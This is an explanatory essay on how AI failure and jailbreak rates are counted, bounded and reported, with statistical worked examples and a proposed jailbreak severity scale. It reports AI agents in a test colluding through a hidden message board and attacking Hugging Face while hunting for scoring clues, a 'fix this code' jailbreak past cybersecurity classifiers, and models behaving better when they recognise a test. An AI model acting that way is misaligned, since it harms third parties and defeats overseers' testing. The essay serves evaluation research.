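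Several proposals would improve the data. Abraham and colleagues call for mandatory incident reports in a standard format, linked to information about how each system is used, and for better reporting of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues want companies to supply figures on how common harms are when they are too private to reach the news. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that AI companies keep systematic logs of their models' misbehaviour. Such logs would make the count of failures more complete, but calculating a rate would also require a record of how much the models were used.

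### One break-in or 700 failures

Even with complete records, people can disagree about what counts as one failure. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a cybersecurity test. They were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to message each other through a shared software store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents that joined the attack seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

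| Agents in the denominator | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched (assuming 30,000) | about 2% |
| Agents that used the message board (about 1,200) | about 58% |
| Agents on the board at least four hours before the attack began (533) | over 90% |

The last two rates differ partly because of exposure. The board opened on July 8 and the attack took off on July 11, so some of the 1,200 agents had probably finished before they could join it. The 90% is therefore a better estimate of how willing agents on the board were to take part, but a poor one for agents in general, because many that found the board had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat.

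For Hugging Face, this was one break-in, and an engineer looking for causes could also sensibly count it as one. The agents shared discoveries, gave each other assignments and persuaded newcomers to help. One fault in their environment led to many failures, as when a piece of debris wears through several fuel rods, and properly isolating the agents might have prevented all of them.

Treating the 700 attackers as independent failures would also give a misleading forecast. If each of the 30,000 agents had an independent 2.3% chance of attacking, nearly every repeat of the test would produce between 600 and 800 attackers. But the agents shared a message board, so a repeat could produce hundreds of attackers, or perhaps none if no agent discovered the board.

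Counting the break-in as one incident doesn't show how many agents took part or how readily the others joined. A more useful report would the give the number of participants as well, about 700 of the about 1,200 agents on the message board. Calculating a rate of break-ins per test would also require the number of similar tests OpenAI had run. METR investigated only the period from June 26 to July 13, which OpenAI chose, so it didn't cover the message boards that agents had used during training since May.

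## How much a low or zero count can show

Darlington's nine fuel defects come to 0.006% of bundles or 1.6 per million elements. Both rates are based on the same nine defects, so the element rate has no more evidence behind it, even though it looks more impressive. If defects occur independently, a count of nine is consistent with a long-run average from about 4 to 17 (a 95% interval). That puts the bundle rate between 0.003% and 0.011% and the element rate between 0.7 and 3.1 per million, about a fourfold range in each case.

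The precision of a rate depends on the number of failures. With x failures, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x times the rate, if x is above about 30. Kalra and Paddock used this formula in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report on testing driverless cars, to show that estimating a rate to within 20% takes 96 failures. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles comes from about 180 crashes, so its margin is about 15%. Expressing the rate per million kilometres would lower it to 0.42 but leave the margin at 15%.

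### The rule of three

When a test finds no failures, the estimated rate is zero in every unit, but the true rate may not be. A tester can still ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

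p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For a safety test of 520 prompts with no harmful answers, the limit is 0.6%, or about one in 174. The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so a single harmful answer in 520 would raise the limit to 0.9%.

The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised the rule in medicine in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. A limit of 12% comes from a series of only about 25 patients.

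An upper limit shouldn't be mistaken for an estimate. Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that doing so can make a side effect look more common than it is. If a trial of 3,000 patients found no cases, the limit would be one in 1,000, even if the true rate were one in a million.

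Switching to a smaller unit can also exaggerate the evidence. Suppose a reactor discharges 1,000 CANDU bundles with no defects. The upper limit is 3 per 1,000 bundles or, counting the 37,000 elements, 81 per million elements. If elements fail independently, these limits are equivalent, since 37 × 81 per million is about 3 per 1,000. But if all the elements in a bundle always failed together, there would be only 1,000 independent trials, and the limit for elements would also be 3 per 1,000.

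### A billion hours without a failure

The certification limit for an aircraft system is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing through testing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument about the software that controls aircraft and reactors. Their main example is a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or an average of one failure every ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years on one computer or 114 years on 10,000 computers.

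They also converted the requirement into a rate per input. A flight-control program that reads new inputs ten times a second gets 360,000 of them in ten hours, so the requirement allows it to fail on at most 2.8 inputs in every million billion. That rate is far smaller than one in a billion, so the test needs many more inputs and still takes 1.14 million years.

The test gets shorter only if engineers can run it faster than real use. If a system gets one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. This helps with equipment that only has to act in emergencies, because engineers can simulate emergencies instead of waiting for them. If a valve closes correctly in 3,000 simulated emergencies, and the simulations resemble real emergencies, its failure probability is below one in 1,000 per demand, with 95% confidence.

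Butler and Finelli considered two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer. For one program, the extrapolation required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years on average.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about one in 90 million. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as 1%. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring such joint failures directly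 would again require an impossibly long test.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concluded that scientifically justifiable levels of reliability are fairly modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli would have partly agreed, since they accepted that fast tests of a slow system could demonstrate even extreme reliability.

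### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety relative to American drivers' 2013 record. All distances below are for 95% confidence.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
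| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

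Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost exactly the shortest distance in the column for deaths. That distance is enough only if nobody dies. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and meeting it would still show only that the cars were no worse than the average driver of 2013.

The table also shows that counting a more common kind of failure is a legitimate way to get more evidence from the same miles. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so a fleet can prove a low injury rate much sooner than a low death rate. Using the injury rate to draw a conclusion about deaths requires assuming that the two rates fall together.

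### What the testers already knew

These calculations treat the test as the only source of information. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, a co-author of a later reanalysis objected that nobody would build a driverless car without precautions that already gave some confidence in it. The reanalysis instead examined how much safe driving adds to that confidence. The co-author acknowledged that strong claims are still hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

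Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much prior beliefs can change the upper limit. An established dye for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye causes none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye, or 12 times the old dye's rate. But if doctors had expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and had been 95% sure that its rate was below 0.75%, combining that belief with the results from the 167 patients would lower the limit to 0.11%.

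Most of that precision comes from the doctors' belief, since data from 167 patients provide little information about a risk of one in 1,000. Winkler and colleagues reply that leaving out knowledge can also mislead. The daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for certain rare disorders after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three's upper limit is supposed to be cautious, but using it as the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%, lower than the 5% estimated from everything the doctors knew about the test.

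The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, so it should take strong evidence to believe that a new model has no universal jailbreak.

### How far a clean result should shift the odds

A likelihood ratio separates the strength of a test result from what people believed beforehand. It is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is safe. Multiplying the initial odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the ratio to calculate which claims a clean safety test can support.

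Kaur compares an unsafe model, which gives harmful answers at a rate p, with a safer one whose rate is half as high. After n prompts with no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2).

A ratio near 1 means the result is nearly worthless as evidence. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts and an unsafe rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was unsafe should still think there is a 43% chance after seeing no harmful answers. An unsafe model would pass this test with no harmful answers 59% of the time.

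The same 520 prompts are much more informative if an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1% of the time. The ratio is then 0.07, which lowers a 50% suspicion to 7%.

Kaur also gives the number of prompts needed to meet several standards of proof:

| Standard for a clean result | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being unsafe halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
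| Unsafe model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The figure of 299 prompts comes from using the rule of three in reverse, since 3 divided by a 1% harm rate is about 300. An unsafe model with that harm rate would get through all 299 without a harmful answer about 5% of the time. A safer model with a harm rate of 0.5% would do so only 22% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore 5%/22%, which lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about 4.5. The odds would fall twentyfold only if the safer model always passed.

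The standard of evidence should depend on what is at stake. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator then needs evidence that lowers those odds a hundredfold before allowing the release.

Kaur calls the most that any single result can shift the odds, within a given budget, the "evidential ceiling". Suppose that testers can afford 100,000 independent trials and want a clean result to at least halve the odds. Setting e^(−np/2) to one half gives

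p = 2 × ln 2/100,000 ≈ 1.4 in 100,000.

If the unsafe rate is lower than this, even a perfect score on all 100,000 trials falls short of the standard. Kaur concludes that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. A million trials would lower the boundary to 1.4 in a million, while a standard that required a tenfold drop in the odds would raise it to 4.6 in 100,000.

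A clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. If an unsafe model answers harmfully 0.1% of the time, one harmful answer in 520 prompts raises the odds that the tested model is unsafe by a factor of 1.5, while a clean result lowers them by a factor of 1.3. If an unsafe model's rate is 1%, a clean result lowers the odds by a factor of 14. Even one harmful answer lowers them by a factor of nearly seven, because an unsafe model would have produced about five.

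Comparing two models takes more prompts than checking one. If a new model cuts the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

### Tests that tell safe models from unsafe ones

The formula also works for skilled attackers. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing campaign gets harmful answers from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it gets them from a safe one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

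[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match that if the unsafe rate were 0.1%.

If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, five failures in a row cut the odds that a model is unsafe by less than a factor of eight. If it succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failures provide no evidence. Kaur therefore argues that a test's value depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe models. An attack success rate can't measure this difference, because it describes only how often the attack works on the models tested.

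To estimate q₁, testers can run the campaign on a model they know is unsafe. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe. The AI Security Institute's testers have a perfect record, so they are clearly good at breaking models, but nobody can tell from that record how often they would break one that was safe enough.

Here, too, each campaign counts as one trial. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous answer, those prompts make up a single trial. A second trial requires starting again with another tester who knows nothing about the first trial. Counting the prompts as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

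### What the calculation assumes

Kaur's sample sizes assume approximately independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. A judge that misses half of all harmful answers would halve the measured rate and double the number of prompts needed. The harm rates are also assumptions, as is the choice to compare each unsafe model with one that is half as harmful. If the safe model never gave harmful answers, a clean result would be about twice as informative, and the boundary for 100,000 trials would fall to 0.7 in 100,000.

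The largest assumption is that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Without some link between the test and actual use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on harm in use, however many prompts it has.

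A model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Running the campaign on a known unsafe model would then overestimate q₁, and a failed campaign would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### When 10,000 attempts are worth 1,700

Suppose testers make 50 attempts at each of 200 goals. Attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, so the 10,000 attempts contain less information than 10,000 independent ones. Statisticians measure the loss with the correlation ρ between two attempts at the same goal, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always have the same result.

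Let v be the variance of a single attempt's result, and let m be the number of attempts at each goal. Each attempt contributes v to the variance of the total for one goal, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρv. The variance is therefore

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For independent attempts it would be mv. The factor in brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the number of attempts by it gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, and the effective sample size for 10,000 attempts is 10,000/5.9, or about 1,700.

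Making more attempts at the same goals adds little to the effective sample size. With 500 attempts at each of the 200 goals, or 100,000 in all, it rises only to about 1,960, and it can never exceed 200/0.1, or 2,000. Spreading the original 10,000 attempts over 1,000 goals would raise it to about 5,300.

If all 10,000 attempts fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of 0.03% for independent attempts and 0.18% for the effective sample size of 1,700. The higher figure is approximate because the design effect describes variance rather than the chance of seeing no successes. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from goal to goal. With ρ at 0.1, that model gives a limit of about 0.09%, three times the figure for independent attempts. Testers can't estimate ρ from a result with no successes, so they have to use other data.

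Testers can avoid estimating ρ by counting goals instead of attempts. If 50 attempts at each of the 200 goals produced no successes, the upper limit is 3/200, or 1.5% of goals. This limit assumes only that the goals are independent of one another, but they may not be, because benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 150 independent prompts, and the rough limit after no successes would be 2% instead of 0.6%.

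### Searching where failures are likely

Clustering can also make rare failures cheaper to measure. To estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10%, testers would need about ten million random inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduced the number needed by testing more often where a model tends to fail. ("Five nines" means 99.999% reliability.)

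Researchers turned nine school maths problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. Three small AI models answered each version several times, and a wrong majority answer counted as a failure. The failures were concentrated on particular numbers. On one template, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

The method starts by drawing versions at random. After each round, it raises the chance of drawing the names and numbers that appeared in failures. After ten rounds, it mixes in some of the original distribution so every version can still come up.

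The failures in such a sample are far more common than in the full set, so each has to count for less. Let P(z) be the chance of drawing an input z in the original distribution and Q(z) its chance in the new one. The estimated failure rate from n inputs is

(1/n) × the sum of P(z)/Q(z) over all the failures.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs are known to be risky, and testers draw 500 inputs from those and 500 from the rest. They find 50 failures among the risky inputs and none among the others. The raw failure rate is 5%, but the testers drew risky inputs 50 times as often as they would have in a random sample. Each failure therefore counts as 1/50 of a failure, so the estimated rate is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. Testers would need a random sample of about 50,000 inputs to find as many failures.

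Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer model calls than random sampling for the same precision. The largest reduction was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, with a majority vote of 16 answers. On the same template, the reduction was about threefold with eight answers and almost disappeared with four. Most of the other reductions were less than tenfold. Voting helps because it removes occasional random mistakes and leaves the ones a model makes consistently.

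The method still distinguished models that an ordinary test would rate as equally good. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of versions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. But the lowest rate the method estimated, apart from cases with no failures, was about 17 in 100,000, so Kim and colleagues haven't yet shown that it can measure five-nines reliability. The method also has to find some failures before it can target its search, which takes longer the rarer they are.

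The main danger is a different kind of failure among inputs that testers rarely draw. In the example with 1,000 inputs, each of the 500 ordinary inputs has a weight of almost two, because testers drew them about half as often as a random sample would. A single failure among them would triple the estimated rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. Finding no failures among them is weak reassurance, because by the rule of three up to 0.6% of ordinary inputs could still fail, six times the estimate for all inputs.

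If the testers' sampling method can never draw some inputs, the formula leaves out any failures among them, and the estimate can look precise while being far too low. Kim and colleagues could guard against this because they had a complete list of versions and knew how likely each one was. Nobody has such a list for jailbreaks, and an attacker's next technique may be one the testers' method could never have drawn.

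## What a comparable and honest rate must state

Anyone can calculate a confidence interval from a count of failures and a number of independent trials, but many published rates omit both numbers. The organisation whose product or attack is being tested usually chooses the unit. A developer checking a new safeguard may want the rate per attempt, while a government deciding whether to allow a release may care more about how many hours an attacker needs. Readers with a different decision to make need some way to recalculate the figure.

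People who report failure rates can make them comparable by agreeing on a unit or by publishing the raw counts, from which readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### One agreed unit or the raw counts

The argument for a single unit is strongest where everyone currently reports something different. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) complained that the AI developers who published safety results used narrow and idiosyncratic sets of tests. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluations of the leading models used only 12 of them. In response, Kaiyom and colleagues ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models. MLCommons's resilience gap and FAR.AI's cost per jailbreak are similar efforts for jailbreaks. Readers can rank models on such a measure without arithmetic, and developers can't pick the most flattering unit.

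The weakness of using a single unit is that it measures only one thing. For example, readers can't work out from a resilience gap how many harmful requests a persistent attacker would eventually get answered.

Outsiders can't recompute figures from a classified benchmark, whatever the unit, though the government can still use them in its own decisions. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that US agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models.

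### The IAEA's questionnaire

The nuclear industry faced this choice in 2007, when utilities and fuel makers were calculating failure rates by at least three methods. The IAEA called for a uniform method, but it also collected the counts needed for all of them. An expert group wrote a spreadsheet questionnaire that asked for these figures for every year from 1994 to 2006:

- the number of leaking assemblies and leaking rods, and the type of failure
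- the number of fresh assemblies loaded
- the number of assemblies in the cores of reactors that refuelled that year and of those that didn't
- the length of the operating cycle, and the enrichment and energy output of the failed fuel
- the plants with no failures

The last item is easy to overlook. Without it, an analyst can't tell a plant that had no leaks from one that didn't reply.

The responses covered 93% of the reactors that operated in the period and about 96% of the reactor-years. The IAEA graded each country's data, rating 18 countries complete and three partly complete. It relied on published reports for four more countries and had no data for five places. The grades should be read with some care, because the IAEA rated Canada complete even though the data left out four Canadian reactors, which accounted for 52 of the country's 234 reactor-years.

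Confidentiality probably helped. The IAEA suggested that respondents write "PWR-1" instead of a plant's name, and it accepted combined figures for whole fleets, as it did for the French and American data. It also agreed to publish only calculated rates, not the tables countries submitted.

The IAEA can recompute its rates by any method, but its readers mostly can't. The exception is the worked example for Japan in 2006, which includes the counts. Readers can divide the two leaking PWR assemblies by the 816 discharged or by the 3,579 in all the cores. But they can't apply EPRI's method, because the example doesn't give the number of those 3,579 that were in reactors that refuelled that year.

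AI developers have a further reason for secrecy, since a list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers. But they could follow the IAEA's approach and number the goals instead of printing them. A table could then show that goal 17 had three successes in 50 attempts without revealing the goal or the jailbreaks that worked.

### Counts also need definitions

A leaking fuel rod is fairly easy to define, but a successful jailbreak isn't, so publishing counts is less useful for AI than it was for fuel. Chouldechova and colleagues, who argued that comparisons of attack success rates are often unsound, recommend that testers define what they are measuring and make sure that the quantities they compare would support the conclusion they want to draw. They also recommend that testers check that answering each test request would be harmful, report the judge's error rates separately for each model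 and each attack technique, and correct for any large differences.

In the papers that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed, the definition of the success rate was often ambiguous, and the published code often left out the calculation. These problems usually can't be fixed afterwards unless the testers logged their results in great detail. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own paper because existing logs weren't good enough.

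A report must also include the judge's instructions and scoring rule, not just the name of the AI model that acted as judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six ways of judging jailbreaks and found that they differed substantially in how well they agreed with people, even when the same model did the judging. One of the better methods first checks whether the tested model refused, then scores how specific and convincing the answer is. Another breaks the harmful request into smaller criteria.

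Testers who only want to show that a failure is possible don't need a rate, because one harmful answer is enough.

### An invented campaign in four units

Suppose that five testers spend two weeks, or 400 hours in all, attacking a model. They have 200 goals and make 50 attempts at each. Forty attempts succeed, on 12 of the goals, and the successes use two distinct techniques. (All of these numbers are invented.)

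| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 40/10,000 | 0.4% succeed |
| Goals | 12/200 | 6% achieved |
| Hours per success | 400/40 | 10 hours |
| Hours per technique | 400/2 | 200 hours |

A reader who had only the first figure might try to work out the second. If every attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, the share of goals achieved within 50 attempts would be

1 − 0.996^50 = 18%,

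or 36 goals instead of 12. The prediction is three times too high because the successes clustered on a few goals.

A developer may also need the number of successes for each goal, which the totals don't show. Suppose a developer suspends accounts after ten suspicious requests and wants to know what share of goals an attacker would achieve by then. If the 40 successes were spread as evenly as possible over the 12 goals, the formula for repeated attempts gives 3.2%. With the same totals, it gives 1.6% if one goal had 29 successes and the other 11 had one each.

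The stopping rule also affects the rate per attempt. These testers made all 50 attempts at every goal. If they had stopped at the first success on each goal, they would have recorded 12 successes in roughly 9,500 attempts, or about 0.13%, a third of the published figure. The rate per goal would still have been 6%.

A statement of the result could be as short as this:

> Over two weeks in March, five testers made 50 attempts at each of 200 harmful requests, using the public version of the model with its normal safeguards. They did not stop after a success. Forty of the 10,000 attempts succeeded (0.4%), on 12 of the 200 requests (6%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 10% if requests are independent). The successes used two techniques. The work took 400 hours. An automated judge flagged 55 responses. Two people read all 55 and confirmed 40 as harmful under the published scoring rule. They also read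 300 of the other responses, chosen at random, and found none harmful. The team fixed the number of attempts and the scoring rule before testing. A data file lists the successes for each numbered request.

The interval applies to the rate per goal. Treating all 10,000 attempts as independent would give an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5% for the rate per attempt. But the successes came from only 12 goals, so the interval is at least as wide as 0.2% to 0.6%, and wider if a few goals account for most of the successes.

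The statement also lets readers find its weakest point, the check for missed successes. By the rule of three, finding no harmful responses among 300 means that up to 1% of the unflagged responses could still be harmful. That is about 100 responses, more than twice the number the testers found. They would have to read about 750 responses and find none harmful to bring the limit down to 40.

People tend to shorten statements like this when they repeat them, so the unit should be in the same sentence as the rate. In December 2026 iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported from Gray Swan's tracker that attackers compromised two of Google's models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gave both percentages as attack success rates but left out the 15 attacks. A reader of the second article could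 take 2.3% as the chance that a single attack works, which could be as low as 0.15%. The mistake is easier to make because Gray Swan reports its chemical and biological results as the chance of a break within one attempt.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Even a completely stated rate counts all 12 achieved goals equally. It would be 6% whether all 12 produced hacking advice found in an ordinary textbook, or 11 did and one produced a working attack on a power grid. Some people conclude that no rate is enough and that somebody has to grade each failure by how much harm it could do.

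This became a practical problem after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code". After learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

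Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor. The company had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and Amazon's technique got only requests within that margin past the classifiers. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most and called the government's response disproportionate, but admitted that it knew few of the details.

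Whether the safeguards failed therefore depends on the definition of failure. Amazon found several failures if the term covers any request that gets past a classifier meant to block it, but none if a failure has to give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had a similar disagreement with an outside hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

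### "Over 99%" of what?

Before bringing the model back, Anthropic trained a new classifier and announced that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) restated this as over 99% of attempts. Anthropic may have meant attempts, but a "case" could also be a whole conversation or one of many rewordings of the prompt.

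The number of cases is also missing. Even with no failures, it takes about 300 independent cases to show with 95% confidence that a classifier blocks more than 99%. A hundred would show only that it blocks more than 97%.

The figure also covers only one technique, which Anthropic had already trained the classifier to stop. It is good evidence that the company fixed the reported problem, but almost no evidence about the next technique. An attacker who made 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic answers that the few responses that get through may not contain enough detail to help with a cyberattack, but a percentage of cases can't support that claim about severity.

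A classifier that blocked every request would score 100%, so the figure also needs a false-alarm rate beside it. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, but didn't say how much more. At launch, the company had said that the safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), but that isn't a false-alarm rate. If the topics the safeguards cover came up in 4% of sessions, they could activate in every one of those sessions, including the harmless ones, and stay under 5%.

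It is also unclear who checked the 99% figure. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reported that CAISI had verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic didn't claim this in its announcement.

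### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes and is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

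| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

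The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance if the problem will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example of each extreme. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and help with a database attack that common tutorials already explain is CJS-0.

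Three of the axes resemble the denominators people argue about. Breadth is close to a success rate per goal, ease of weaponization partly reflects the rate per attempt, and discoverability partly reflects the hours needed to find the technique. Capability gain is the new axis, because none of the usual rates measures it.

Adding the scores makes some sense because Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. That makes the scale roughly logarithmic, and adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. But a sum also lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. A jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 4 on everything else totals 13. One that scores 4 for capability gain, 4 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability totals only 9, though it gives an attacker far more capability.

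A newer version, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, deals with this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released it in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four very similar axes, each scored from 0 to 3, and says capability gain limits how much the other three can change the final rating. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

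### Objections to the scale

The level of a jailbreak can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, since every scanner detects Log4Shell. The levels are useful for deciding how urgently to respond, because the jailbreak would give attackers something new only in the earlier case. But they are a poor way to track safeguards over time. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, many of a developer's jailbreaks could fall to CJS-0 without the developer fixing any of them. A published level should therefore include the date it was assigned.

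Resilient Cyber objects that the scale ignores where the model is used. The same jailbreak matters much more if the model can change a company's live systems than if it only answers customers' questions. Security teams learned this from CVSS, which rates a flaw without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or can reach it. Microsoft similarly holds, according to Kumari in *Explained*, that an incident's severity should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than on the technique. But a developer has to grade a jailbreak before knowing everywhere customers use the model. The companies using it can then adjust the grade, though Resilient Cyber expects that most won't bother, as happened with CVSS.

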